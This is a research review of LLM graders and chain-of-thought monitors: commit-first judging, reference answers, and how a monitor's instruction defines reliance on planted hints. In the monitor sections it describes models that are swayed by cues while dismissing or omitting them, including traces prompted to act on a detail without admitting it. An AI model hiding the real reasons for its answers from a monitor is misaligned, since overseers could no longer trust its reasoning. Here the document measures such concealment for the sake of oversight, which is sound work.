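A grader can also work out its own answer and compare it with the answers it is grading. The idea goes back at least to Zheng, Chiang and colleagues' *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). They noticed that GPT-4 misjudged answers to elementary mathematics problems it could solve when asked separately. They tried three instructions on ten questions, presenting the two candidate answers in both orders.

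| Instruction | Wrong answers called correct |
|---|---|
| Default | 14 of 20 |
| Answer the question independently, then grade | 6 of 20 |
| Compare with a reference answer | 3 of 20 |

The "reference" was GPT-4's own answer, produced in a separate call. The second and third instructions both rely on GPT-4's ability to solve the problem, but differ in whether it could see the candidate answers while solving it. When it could, it often repeated their mistake in its own working. The gap between 6 and 3 is too small to mean much by itself, and the test didn't count right answers that GPT-4 rejected.

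*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found a much larger gap with a small grader, Qwen3-4B, on school mathematics. The model that wrote the answers had been rewarded for winning this grader's approval, so its mistakes were unusually convincing.

| Instruction | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Score the answer | 90.6% | 96.5% |
| Solve the problem yourself, then score | 71.9% | Not reported |
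| Write down your own answer, then compare | 1.2% | Not reported |
| Solve without seeing the answer, accept only a match | 1.0% | 97% |

The first and last rows cover 1,319 questions, and the middle two cover a subset of 128. The last instruction removed almost all false acceptances without losing any correct ones. In the third row, the grader could see the candidate's answer throughout but had to write "My answer: ..." before comparing the two. Zhou concludes that committing to an answer first is what matters, whether or not the grader can see the candidate's answer.

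That conclusion may be too strong, because the grader probably had less room to write a solution under the second instruction. The standard prompt called for a structured reply with the score first, and limited it to 256 tokens (word fragments). A grader that followed this format would have given its score before writing any solution. The standard prompt also told it to solve the problem independently, so even the first row doesn't test grading without that advice. The results do show that asking a grader to solve the problem achieves little unless the format makes it produce an answer.

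A simple bound explains why commitment works. A grader that solves the problem independently and accepts only a matching answer can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so

false acceptance rate ≤ 1 − the grader's own solve rate on those problems

Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of these problems, so if it had compared each candidate answer with its own independent solution, it would have accepted at most about 7% of the wrong ones. It accepted 71.9% under the second instruction, so it can't have been making that comparison. A grader that compares answers this way will also reject a right answer whenever its own is wrong. If it solves only 60% of the problems that the candidate got right, it will wrongly reject the other 40%.

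Writing a solution before grading helped only the graders that were good enough to solve the programming problems themselves. Zhou let each grader choose among 16 programs per problem and compared how often it approved its choice with how often that program passed hidden tests. Writing a solution first reduced the gap from 38 percentage points to 23 for Qwen3-8B, but increased it from 59 to 64 for the 1.7B version, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

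Telling a grader to be strict doesn't have the same effect. Under a strict prompt, Llama 3.1 8B accepted none of the wrong programs but only 10% of the right ones. Under a more balanced prompt, it accepted 92% of the wrong programs and 97% of the right ones. The change in wording made it accept far more programs, but it was poor at telling right programs from wrong ones under both prompts.

### When the grader makes the same mistake

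Commonly used software doesn't apply the commit-first method. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, examined 24 default grading setups from eight vendors. None made the grader commit to its own answer before seeing the candidate answer. Nine told the grader to solve the problem step by step with the candidate answer already in view. All nine contain the same typing error, which shows that they come from one prompt.

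Gozel, who is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, then tested the method on four small programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 96 programs per run, in rounds of eight, and each round built on the two best programs so far. Half of each program's score came from visible tests and half from a grader, Claude Opus 4.8. Gozel counted the programs that scored at least 0.8 but failed hidden tests.

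| Task | Standard grading, two runs | Commit-first grading, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 |
| Reading durations from text | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 |

In the first task, the winning program merged intervals that don't touch, such as (1, 2) and (3, 4). The standard grader's explanation correctly described what the faulty line did, but cited it as a reason for full marks. Commit-first grading eliminated the problem because Opus's own solution was right. In the second task, Opus's own program accepted badly formed durations, so comparing candidates with it rewarded the same fault. The other two tasks were so easy that none of the programs were wrong.

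When Gozel separately asked Opus to solve the interval task, it succeeded in one of three attempts. Its two perfect runs may have been partly luck, since a wrong first solution could have led to grading errors in either. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the task in all three attempts, and under standard grading it misjudged only 4 of 96 programs. A developer can't infer from a model's general strength whether solving first will help on a particular task.

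### Checking against a reference

When a grader is given a correct reference answer from another source, its verdict no longer depends on whether it can solve the problem itself. *No Free Labels* (2025) reports that without a correct reference, graders agree with experts only on questions the graders can answer themselves. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested graders in three languages and found that they tended to accept wrong answers when they had no reference. Adding a reference reversed as many as 85% of verdicts in some settings, and human annotations generally supported the changes.

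Having something to check against may help graders more on some kinds of question than others. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), it helped both when a full answer had to mention every correct item and when any one of several was enough. The gain was about a third smaller when one item was enough, though the difference could be due to chance. A grader told to match a single reference might also reject a good answer for being different. On open-ended tasks, it also matters how the prompt uses the reference. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), 11 graders averaged 72.3% accuracy without a reference, and 74.0% and 74.8% with two existing prompts that included one. The researchers' own prompt, which based the comparison more directly on the reference, did better than both.

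Graders don't always follow a reference that contradicts what they learned in training. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and adjusted the candidate answers to match. The graders' scores became unreliable, even though the instruction gave them the standard to apply. A grader that ignores a false reference may also override a correct one that is newer than its training data.

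Many prompts give the grader both a reference answer and the model's reasoning. In *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026), a program checks mathematics answers first, and a grader handles only those the program can't match to the reference. The grader receives the question, the reference, the extracted answer and the model's full response, and decides whether the extracted answer is equivalent to the reference. The full response may clarify an ambiguous answer, but otherwise it adds little to the comparison and could still sway the grader. A prompt in *Do Before You Judge* (2025) tells the grader to solve the problem step by step, then compare its result with both the reference and the candidate's answer. Since the candidate's answer is in the same prompt, the grader's solution may not be independent of it.

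### The same argument as a rebuttal

Sometimes a grader reads reasoning that argues against an answer it has already given. Kim and Khashabi found that models yield more readily to a user's objection than to a rival answer presented alongside the original. Their experiment also varied how much reasoning the objection contained. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions, and each then saw a conflicting answer from another model. The conflicting answer was correct whenever the original was wrong. The table shows averages over the eight models.

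| How the rival answer appears | Right rival accepted | Wrong rival accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side with the original, for judging | 56% | 31% |
| User's follow-up with the full reasoning | 66% | 45% |
| User's follow-up with about half the reasoning | 52% | 34% |
| User's follow-up with the answer only | 32% | 16% |
| User's follow-up saying "The answer should be C" | 93% | 76% |

Graders accepted correct rival answers 11 percentage points more often, and wrong ones 14 points more often, when they saw the full argument in a follow-up instead of a side-by-side comparison. The effect varied widely between models. Llama 3.3 70B accepted wrong rivals 43% of the time side by side and 80% of the time in a follow-up, while GPT-4.1 accepted them 13% and 24% of the time. Only GPT-4o-mini accepted more rivals, both correct and wrong, in the side-by-side comparison.

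Adding a full argument to an answer-only follow-up also raised correct acceptance by 35 points and false acceptance by 29. The averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.5 for both versions, so the reasoning made models more willing to change their answers without making them much better at choosing when to. The reasoning still had some value as evidence. In a sample of 319 exchanges, another model rated the rival's reasoning slightly better than the original's when the answer changed, and clearly worse when it didn't. A confident assertion with no reasoning persuaded models most, as with the expert's unsupported verdict in the experiment by Brown and colleagues.

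### Giving reasons before the score

The instruction also determines whether the grader gives its own reasons before or after the score. A language model writes its reply in order, so a score that comes first can't depend on the explanation that follows. The explanation then tends to justify the score already given.

In the code-quality project, Wahi tested having the grader write its rationale before its score. Wahi first spent four rounds tightening the definitions in the rubric, capping the scores for certain faults and adding verification steps. The grader initially matched the reference rating exactly on 46.3% of the 54 codebases. It never exceeded that share during the four rounds, and ended at 42.6%. In the next round, Wahi left the rubric unchanged and had the grader write its rationale first. Exact agreement rose to 51.9%, and the average error fell from 0.72 to 0.57 points. The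 verification steps may have achieved little in the earlier rounds because the grader still gave its score first.

The gain is promising but small, at five more codebases than in the previous round and three more than with the original instruction. These results come from single runs, and models generated most of the reference ratings. Wahi doesn't report whether the grader became less generous to bad code or less harsh to good code. In its most striking earlier errors, the grader was too generous. For example, it gave a service 4 out of 5 for robustness when an expert had given it a 1 because of a memory leak.

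Reasoning before giving a verdict doesn't always help. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, the 11 graders were right 71.2% of the time when they reasoned first and 72.3% with the basic prompt. Those tasks are open-ended, so they often have no single result to work out. Whether the reasoning or the verdict comes first in the reply should also matter less for models that reason at length before replying, although Wahi's experiment doesn't test this.

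## How a monitor's instruction defines what to flag

A grader can often check an answer against a reference, but a monitor seldom has one, because nobody can list in advance every way an agent's reasoning might go wrong. The monitor's instruction therefore has to define what counts as a fault. Suppose a developer wants to know when outside suggestions sway a model's answers. A monitor told to "flag reasoning that uses the suggestion" could flag every reasoning trace that mentions a suggestion, or only those that give it as a reason for the answer. Both readings are sensible, but they can produce very different results.

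### Mentioned or relied on

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 reasoning traces to judge whether each trace acknowledged a planted hint. The traces came from twelve open-weight models that answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint toward a wrong answer, and included only cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer. The hints included a professor's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given before, and a letter that the grading program supposedly expected.

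| Classifier | Traces that acknowledge the hint |
|---|---|
| A list of 38 keyword patterns | 74.4% |
| The same list, then a panel of three language models for traces with no match | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, judging whether the hint was a reason for the answer | 69.7% |

The keyword list detected whether a trace mentioned the hint, while Sonnet judged whether the trace relied on it. The next table shows how each definition treats four kinds of trace, all from a model that switched its answer to B after reading that a professor favours B.

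| What the trace does | Mentions the hint? | Relies on the hint? |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses B because the professor favours it | Yes | Yes |
| Notes the professor's view, then works through the chemistry and also arrives at B | Yes | No |
| Notes the professor's view, dismisses it, then argues for B | Yes | No |
| Argues for B without referring to the professor | No | No |

The second kind was common. With the professor hint, the keyword-and-panel pipeline found an acknowledgment in 97.3% of traces and Sonnet in 53.9%. They agreed on 56.5% of these traces, compared with about 54% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.06.

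The low kappa reflects disagreement that ran almost entirely one way. The pipeline accepted 883 traces that Sonnet rejected, while Sonnet accepted only two that the pipeline rejected. For this hint, the difference therefore looks like a change of operating point, with both classifiers ranking the traces in much the same order and Sonnet applying a higher cut-off.

The other hints don't all fit that pattern. When the hint was a fake answer key in the question's metadata, Sonnet alone accepted 297 traces and the pipeline alone accepted 151. In one of Young's examples, Sonnet took a statement in the trace that an answer fits "the expected format" as an indirect reference to the metadata, but the statement contains none of the keywords. For hints about the grading program, the two classifiers disagreed on 19% of traces, but most of those disagreements cancelled out, so the overall rates were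 only 2.9 points apart.

These results don't show which classifier discriminates better, because every trace comes from a model that had switched to the hinted answer. A classifier that accepted every trace would score 100%. Measuring false alarms would require traces from models that read the hint and weren't swayed by it.

### How much of the gap is due to wording

The three classifiers differ in more than their definitions. According to the companion paper, *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the panel and Sonnet received the same prompt, which asked whether the hint was "load-bearing", or whether the reasoning depended on it. Different instructions to the language models therefore can't explain the gap between the pipeline and Sonnet.

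Most of the disagreement between Sonnet and the pipeline seems to come from the order of the pipeline's steps. The pipeline accepts a trace as soon as a keyword matches, so the panel never sees that trace. In Young's breakdown by hint, the keywords alone accepted 96.8% of the traces with the professor hint, and the panel accepted only about ten more. Nearly all of the 883 disagreements are therefore between Sonnet and a keyword list. The panel also read traces cut to 4,000 characters, a small part of the longest ones.

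The keyword figures are uncertain, because the breakdown by hint implies an overall rate of about 82% for the keyword list, while the breakdown by model gives the published 74.4%. If 82% is right, the panel contributed almost nothing, and the study mainly compares a keyword search with one language model. A direct test of wording would be to give the same model the same traces twice and ask once whether each trace mentions the hint and once whether it relies on the hint.

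Even so, a model's ranking can depend heavily on the definition. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models for openness about using hints under the pipeline, with a rate of 98.9%, but seventh under Sonnet, with 68.3%. According to the companion paper, the likely reason is that Sonnet accepted 96.4% of Qwen's traces with the grading-program hint but only 24.2% of those with the professor hint. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth under the pipeline to third under Sonnet. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.67, but with only 12 models the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.90.

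The better definition depends on the monitor's purpose. A developer looking for any sign of outside influence would want to see the traces that name the professor and then claim independent reasoning, because in this dataset the model had changed its answer after reading the hint. A developer measuring whether models admit their reasons would not want to count those traces as admissions. Young doesn't claim that any classifier is correct, and recommends reporting the range of results from several.

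### Verdicts, quotations and examples

In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared different instructions given to the same monitors. The benchmark pairs each of 1,505 examples of misbehaviour with an acceptable response to the same request. The misbehaviour includes violating safety rules or permissions, abandoning a correct answer because of a misleading cue, and exploiting a loophole in the task.

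The simplest instruction is to audit a response for safety and integrity and return true or false, with no definition of misbehaviour. The second also requires the category, the severity and exact quotations as evidence. The third requires only true or false, but first shows the monitor a few labelled examples of good and bad responses. The table gives the share of misbehaviour missed, the share of acceptable responses flagged, and the d′ that these rates imply.

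| Monitor | Verdict only | Quoted evidence | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% missed, 32% false alarms, d′ 0.8 | 25%, 50%, 0.7 | 18%, 48%, 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17%, 41%, 1.2 | 13%, 53%, 1.1 | 22%, 35%, 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15%, 36%, 1.4 | 7%, 58%, 1.3 | 11%, 46%, 1.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30%, 39%, 0.8 | 20%, 36%, 1.2 | 30%, 29%, 1.1 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that changing the prompt mainly moves the operating point, and that it often reduces misses only by raising false alarms. That fits three of the four monitors. When asked for quotations, they missed less but raised more false alarms, and their discrimination (d′) fell slightly. The fourth, Qwen3-14B, missed less and raised slightly fewer false alarms, so its discrimination improved.

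The effect of examples varied more between models than the conclusion suggests. Examples lowered misses and raised false alarms for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, but did the reverse for DeepSeek. For Qwen, misses stayed the same and false alarms fell by ten points. The largest change was in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on safety violations, where misses fell from 49% to 19% and false alarms rose from 29% to 54%. The examples also differed by category of misbehaviour, so they probably hinted at what kind of fault to expect.

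Asking for evidence raised false alarms, which is surprising because the same instruction tells the monitor to be conservative and to report no misbehaviour if the evidence is insufficient. Yang and colleagues suggest that the demand for quotations encourages over-interpretation, since a response about a sensitive subject always contains something to quote. DeepSeek's results on safety violations fit this explanation. It missed only 1% of violations when asked for a verdict alone, so asking for evidence could barely improve detection, and its false alarms rose from 47% to 69%.

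But the evidence instruction also widens the definition. It covers misbehaviour and "misbehavior-driven features" that could reduce safety or integrity, and it includes "minor" as a severity level. That wording could lead a careful reader to flag more responses even without a request for quotations. The experiment changed these parts together, so it can't show which one led to the false alarms.

A better definition may not help with some faults. When a response follows a user's wrong suggestion on a mathematics problem, the monitor may have to solve the problem to notice the error. DeepSeek missed 33% of cases involving misleading cues when given the simplest instruction, 37% when asked for evidence and 50% when given examples.

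Examples used in training can also define misbehaviour too narrowly. After Yang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on insecure code, the share of insecure code it missed fell from 59% to zero, but it missed 86% of the coding responses that exploited a loophole. Examples in a prompt influence a monitor less than training does, but a developer who adds them should still test the monitor on faults that the examples don't cover.

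### A list of warning signs

An instruction can also list signs of suspicious reasoning. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) tested a monitor with such a list on models' answers to clinical multiple-choice questions. Each question had a version ending in a misleading sentence, which either made a false clinical claim or simply stated that a wrong option was correct. The monitor had to distinguish answers that went along with the misleading sentence from answers to the same questions without it.

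The monitor, GPT-4.1-mini, read the original question and either the model's reasoning or its final response. It never saw the misleading sentence or the correct answer. It rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that something outside the clinical evidence had influenced the answer. The neutral prompt left it to the monitor to decide what such influence would look like. The guided prompt added three lists:

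- signs of outside influence, such as deferring to a guideline that isn't in the case, or reaching a conclusion that the reasoning doesn't support
- signs that the evidence drove the answer, such as changing course when a finding points elsewhere
- ordinary features of clinical reasoning that the monitor shouldn't count as influence, such as speculation, hedging, or a medical error with no outside claim behind it

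The table compares the two prompts. The last column gives the share of misled answers that the monitor caught when its threshold was set to falsely flag only 1% of clean answers.

| Text the monitor read | AUROC, neutral and guided | Caught at 1% false alarms, neutral and guided |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B | 0.89, 0.95 | 9%, 65% |
| Reasoning of R1-14B, a small DeepSeek model | 0.76, 0.73 | 2%, 29% |
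| Final response of R1-14B | 0.76, 0.78 | 3%, 13% |
| Final response of GPT-OSS-120B | 0.73, 0.72 | 1%, 4% |
| Final response of GPT-5.4 (reasoning not available) | 0.72, 0.72 | 2%, 4% |

For GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, the lists clearly improved discrimination. Both measures rose, and the rise in AUROC is well outside its margin of error.

On R1-14B's reasoning, the guided prompt slightly lowered the monitor's AUROC but raised the share of misled answers it caught from 2% to 29%. The false alarm rate was the same in both cases, so a looser threshold can't explain the gain. AUROC averages performance over every possible threshold, while a monitor that must rarely raise false alarms uses only the strictest ones. The top scores were about twice as common among misled answers as among clean ones under the neutral prompt, and about 29 times as common under the guided prompt. The lists improved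 the monitor's most confident verdicts but made it slightly worse at ranking the other answers.

Under the bell-curve model, an AUROC of 0.73 corresponds to catching about 7% of misled answers at a 1% false alarm rate, roughly a quarter of what the guided monitor actually caught. A developer choosing between instructions for a monitor with a strict threshold therefore needs to measure the catch rate at that threshold rather than infer it from AUROC.

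The size of the improvement may not carry over to other data. Linzmayer and Elhadad wrote the lists after studying misled answers from the same dataset they used to test them, so they describe the guided results as illustrative. The 1% threshold also depends on only about 12 clean answers for each model, so one or two unusual answers could move it noticeably.

The monitor also had the advantage of reading the question without the misleading sentence, which it would often lack in practice. Any reference to a claim missing from the question was therefore a strong sign of influence, and the guided prompt included an instruction to look for exactly that. A monitor in a hospital would probably read the same patient record as the model, including any misleading note, so the false claim would appear to be part of the evidence.

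The lists helped more with some kinds of influence than others. At a 1% false alarm rate, the guided monitor caught 47% of the traces in which a false clinical claim misled R1-14B, but only 13% of those in which a bare statement of the answer did. The lists were of little use when R1-14B never mentioned the misleading sentence in its reasoning, with an AUROC of 0.59 for the neutral prompt and 0.58 for the guided one.

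The experiment also doesn't separate the effects of the three lists. The list of things *not* to flag might account for much of the gain, since it should lower the scores of clean answers that hedge or contain ordinary mistakes. As printed, the guided prompt also keeps the neutral version's statement that the monitor has no checklist.

### What a detection rate leaves out

Studies of monitors often report only a detection rate, the share of real cases that the monitor flags. That rate means little without the false alarm rate, the share of other cases that the monitor flags by mistake.

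Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, use detection rate as their main measure but also report a combined score that allows a rough estimate of specificity. They gave seven reasoning models tasks containing an irrelevant detail that shifted the models' decisions. For example, a user booking a flight might remark that people have criticised one airline's labour practices. A monitor based on GPT-5 read the reasoning and a description of the detail, then decided whether the detail had played a role.

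For everyday choices such as booking a flight, the monitor detected the influence in 16% of the cases where the model had changed its decision. For choices of programming library, it detected 93%. The combined score, called g-mean², was 0.16 for the everyday choices and 0.81 for the programming ones. In its simplest form, this score is the detection rate multiplied by specificity:

- everyday choices: 0.16 ÷ 0.16 = 1.00
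- programming choices: 0.81 ÷ 0.93 = 0.87

On this estimate, the monitor almost never wrongly reported influence for the everyday choices, but it did so in about 13% of unaffected programming cases. The estimate is rough because the full measure adjusts the detection rate and the published scores combine results from seven models. It also compares two tasks rather than two instructions, so the difference may come from how the models reason about code. Still, a team that had to review every flag would find the 93% much less impressive.

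Changing the monitor's definition could produce the same trade-off. Duzan and Stickland report that many misses came from traces that discussed the irrelevant detail and then explicitly dismissed it, even though the decision had shifted. Their monitor generally treated such dismissals as true. A developer could catch these cases by telling the monitor to flag any trace that mentions the detail, but it would then also flag traces from models that really had set the detail aside.

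Suppose 100 traces come from models that the detail swayed and 100 from models that it didn't. These numbers are invented:

| What the trace does | Swayed | Not swayed |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the detail as a reason | 16 | 1 |
| Mentions the detail and dismisses it | 44 | 39 |
| Never mentions the detail | 40 | 60 |

A monitor told to flag stated reasons catches 16% of the swayed traces and wrongly flags 1% of the others. A monitor told to flag any mention catches 60% and wrongly flags 40%, so specificity falls from 99% to 60%, and d′ falls from 1.3 to 0.5. The extra flags are nearly worthless as evidence, because dismissals of the detail are almost as common among the traces it didn't sway. But the product of detection and specificity rises from 0.16 to 0.36. A combined score can therefore be higher for the looser definition even when a team with limited time for reviews would be better off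 with the stricter one.

The definition also affects the study's main comparison. Duzan and Stickland gave the models the same details in two forms, as a passing remark and with an instruction to act on the detail without admitting it. For the everyday choices, detection was 16% with the passing remark and 62% with the instruction. Their monitor counts a trace as influenced if the model treats the detail as a request to follow, as in "they want X, so I'll go with it". This sensibly lets one definition cover both forms, but a monitor told to flag only bias, and to ignore compliance with a request, would probably find a smaller gap.

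The monitor applied its definition much as people would. Its verdicts matched those of human reviewers in 88.3% of 120 cases, with a kappa of 0.73. But the monitor and the reviewers used the same definition, so their agreement doesn't show that the definition was right for a developer's purpose.

### When a cue only confirms the answer

In some traces, the model mentions a cue, gives a separate argument for the same answer, and presents the cue as agreeing with that argument. A monitor's instruction has to specify whether to flag these traces.

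Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, studied how training models to reason more briefly affects their reasoning traces. In one test, they added a sentence to medical questions saying that most colleagues, or most doctors, favoured a particular wrong option. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then read only the reasoning and judged whether the sentence had influenced the answer.

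Training Qwen3-4B to reason within a tight word budget cut its g-mean² from 0.87 to 0.62. The share of cued answers that presented the colleagues' opinion only as confirmation rose from 11% to 37%. In one trace, the model wrote that colleagues "correctly identify" a drug's adverse effect, as though it had already reached that conclusion. For the larger Qwen3-8B, the main change was that the monitor judged the reasoning to ignore the cue in 40% of cued answers, up from 6%.

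Lewis-Lim and colleagues treat both changes as ways that shorter reasoning hides an influence. For Qwen3-8B, redefining influence could not recover what the trace leaves out. But much of the measured decline for Qwen3-4B depends on what the monitor counts as influence. If it had counted confirmation, the 26-point rise in such traces would not have lowered the score, and there might have been little decline to report.

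Their version of g-mean² would also reward the wider definition without charging for its mistakes. Researchers can't tell whether a cue caused any single answer, because the model might have chosen the same option anyway. They can estimate only the smallest share of cued answers that the cue must have caused, and they score the monitor against that share:

adjusted detection = min(1, share of cued answers flagged ÷ share caused by the cue)

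Suppose that 20 of 100 responses choose option C without the cue and 50 of 100 choose it with the cue. The cue then accounts for at least 30 of those 50 answers, or 60%. A monitor that flags an answer only if it gives the colleagues as the reason might flag 20 of the 50, or 40%, for an adjusted detection of 40% / 60% = 0.67. A monitor that also flags answers citing the colleagues as confirmation might flag 35, or 70%, for the maximum adjusted detection of 1.

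If the cue caused exactly 30 of the answers, at least five of those 35 flags are wrong. They would fall on responses where the model would have chosen C anyway and truthfully noted that colleagues agreed. But the measure counts false alarms only among responses given without the cue and responses where the model rejected the cued option. In neither case can the model cite the cue as confirmation of its answer, so the wrong flags don't lower the score.

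The study used one monitor and one set of definitions, so it doesn't test a change of wording. Its data also can't show whether counting confirmation as influence would help the monitor distinguish answers the cue changed from those it didn't, or only make it flag more. That would require knowing, for each trace, whether the model would have given the same answer without the cue. A developer could estimate this by running each question repeatedly without the cue, then check whether confirmation is more common on questions where the model rarely chooses that answer unaided.

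## Writing instructions that resist framing

A grading instruction resists framing if changes that have no bearing on correctness leave the verdict alone. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) expresses this as an equation for changes to the judged answer. If a change T keeps the answer's facts and logic, an unbiased grader satisfies

E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)]

where x is the grader's full input, s is the score and E is the average over reruns. The equation applies equally well to changes in the instruction, such as a paraphrase, a new order of score levels or a note about tonight's release.

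A grader that fails everything satisfies this equation perfectly and is useless. The verdict also has to change with the evidence. If a change U turns right work into wrong work, the score must fall:

E[s(U(x))] < E[s(x)]

The equation requires *invariance*, and the inequality requires *responsiveness*. Some remedies for framing achieve invariance by making the grader less responsive, even to things it should respond to.

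### Leaving the cue out

Deleting a remark is the surest way to stop a grader from reacting to it. The release date, what happens to low-scoring models and the name of the agent have no bearing on whether a patch works, so the grader loses no useful information when they are deleted. Deleting a reviewer's opinion is harder to justify because the opinion is evidence about whether the patch works.

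A developer can keep a reviewer's opinion out of the prompt and compare it with the grader's verdict afterwards. In the experiment with false expert notes, Claude Opus 4.7 judged 76% of runs correctly when it saw no note. If a reviewer judges 90% correctly and the two make unrelated mistakes, they will agree on 71% of runs, and 97% of those shared verdicts will be right. The developer can accept these and send the other 29% to a person. This method discards anything specific that the reviewer noticed, so a named fault should still go into the prompt, worded as something to check rather than as a finding.

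Earlier verdicts can also reach the grader through the conversation history. According to *AMEL* (2026), a study of how accumulated messages affect judgments, a run of mostly positive or mostly negative verdicts shifts later verdicts, especially on ambiguous items. Grading each item in a fresh conversation prevents this.

### Asking the question both ways

Asking a grader both "Is this correct?" and "Is this wrong?" can expose a bias toward the word "yes" or "no". Suppose a grader gives a piece of work an internal score q, positive if the work seems right and negative if it seems wrong, and has a bias of size a toward "yes". It answers yes to "Is this correct?" when q + a > 0, and yes to "Is this wrong?" when −q + a > 0, so it answers yes to both when q is between −a and a. An equal bias toward "no" makes it answer no to both over the same range. These contradictions occur on borderline work,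 which is the work most worth having a person review.

This check can't detect leniency. If the grader's impression of everything is too favourable, both questions start from the same inflated q, so the two answers agree. *AMEL* describes a similar contrast between two small models, in which negative histories had more effect than positive ones. When the question was reversed, the effect in GPT-4.1 Nano stayed with the word "no", so asking opposite questions would expose it. In Llama 3.2 3B the effect mostly followed the idea of rejection, which opposite questions would not reveal.

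Elkins and Chun point out that the method's main advantage is that logic determines in advance which pair of answers is consistent, so a developer can find contradictions without knowing which work is good. They used opposite statements to audit models' moral judgments, not to improve grading, so the gain in accuracy from escalating contradictions is still unmeasured. The method requires two calls per item and a person to review every conflict. For GPT-5, that person would have reviewed about 11% of replies in the jailbreak task and 2% of comments in the toxicity task.

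A model can also reconcile the two framings itself. In Lim, Kim and Whang's *DeFrame* (2026), a model answers a question, rewrites it in the opposite framing, writes a guideline for treating both versions alike, and then revises its answer. This takes four calls. Across eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, *DeFrame* reduced the difference in bias between positively and negatively framed questions by 92% on BBQ, a benchmark about social stereotypes.

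That figure is evidence only of invariance. Lim and colleagues used BBQ questions that give too little information to answer, so a model that always answered "Unknown" would have scored perfectly. On open-ended requests involving stereotypes, the gap in LLaMA 3.1 8B's rate of harmful responses fell only from 3.1 to 1.7 points. Considering the opposite framing also wasn't always the main cause of the improvement. On questions about disability, having the same model revise its answer cut the gap in bias from 12.3 to 2.1 points, and the full method cut it to 0.2. On questions about gender, revision alone widened the gap from 3.9 to 5.1 points, while the full method narrowed it to 2.5. In all of these tests, the models were responding to questions or requests rather than grading.

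### Averaging over wordings

A simple model shows what averaging can and can't remove. Suppose the score that item i gets under wording w is

score = qᵢ + L + a_w + e

where qᵢ is the item's true quality, L is leniency that the grader shows under every wording, a_w is the effect of the particular wording, and e is noise that changes on every call. With m wordings and k calls under each, the average score is qᵢ + L plus an error with variance

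σ_a² / m + σ_e² / (mk)

More calls under one wording shrink only the noise. More wordings shrink both the noise and the wording effects. Neither changes L.

Suppose a mediocre answer deserves 3.6 on a scale with a pass mark of 4. Suppose also that L is 0.5 points, and that the wording effects and the noise each have a standard deviation of 0.3.

| Calls | Average score | Standard deviation | Chance of a pass |
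|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.1 | 0.42 | 59% |
| Five, one wording | 4.1 | 0.33 | 62% |
| Five, five wordings | 4.1 | 0.19 | 70% |
| Fifty, fifty wordings | 4.1 | 0.06 | 95% |

Averaging makes the score more stable, but in this case it also makes a false acceptance nearly certain. The choice of wordings also matters. If all five begin with "Confirm that", any bias from that phrase is the same in each, so it is part of L and averaging doesn't remove it.

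How a developer combines the verdicts also matters. When Subasic and colleagues took the most common score among five wordings, its correlation with human scores was only 0.44 to 0.47, without the gain from averaging. To reduce the number of calls, they trained a small model to predict when the original prompt's verdict would match the majority, so that only doubtful cases go to the other wordings. They estimate that this cuts the average from five calls to two. However, their calculation applies the model's success rate on stable verdicts to all verdicts. On graded scales, where the original prompt matched the majority only 44% of the time, their error rates imply about three calls.

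Graders also differ in leniency, often by more than the wording effects. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), constant differences between graders accounted for over 94% of the variance in a benchmark's overall score under the default set-up. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) attributes 8.7% of the variation in scores to the grader, 1.2% to the prompting strategy and 5.6% to the interaction between them. The interaction accounts for more than the strategy alone because a strategy that raises one grader's scores may lower another's. For example, one Gemma model gave much lower scores than the other graders under the plainest prompt, but similar scores under the rest. A remedy that works on one grader may therefore not work on another.

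### Why a panel is smaller than it looks

If leniency varies between graders, averaging over several models should remove some of it. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested this by comparing human ratings with those of ten recent models on about 500 sentences for sentiment and as many for toxicity. Averaging three models under the same prompt and scale cut the average bias by 28% for sentiment and 19% for toxicity. Varying the prompt and scale as well raised those figures to 37% and 35%. Averaging a single model's ratings across three levels of prompt detail helped less. Most of the benefit came from adding a second model, and going beyond three added little. The biases were small to begin with, at 0.07 and 0.16 points on a seven-point scale.

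A panel can't average out mistakes that its members share. If k graders make errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation ρ between any two of them, the variance of the panel's mean error is σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k. With independent graders it would be σ² / k. The panel is therefore as informative as

k_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent graders. As k grows, this approaches 1/ρ and never passes it.

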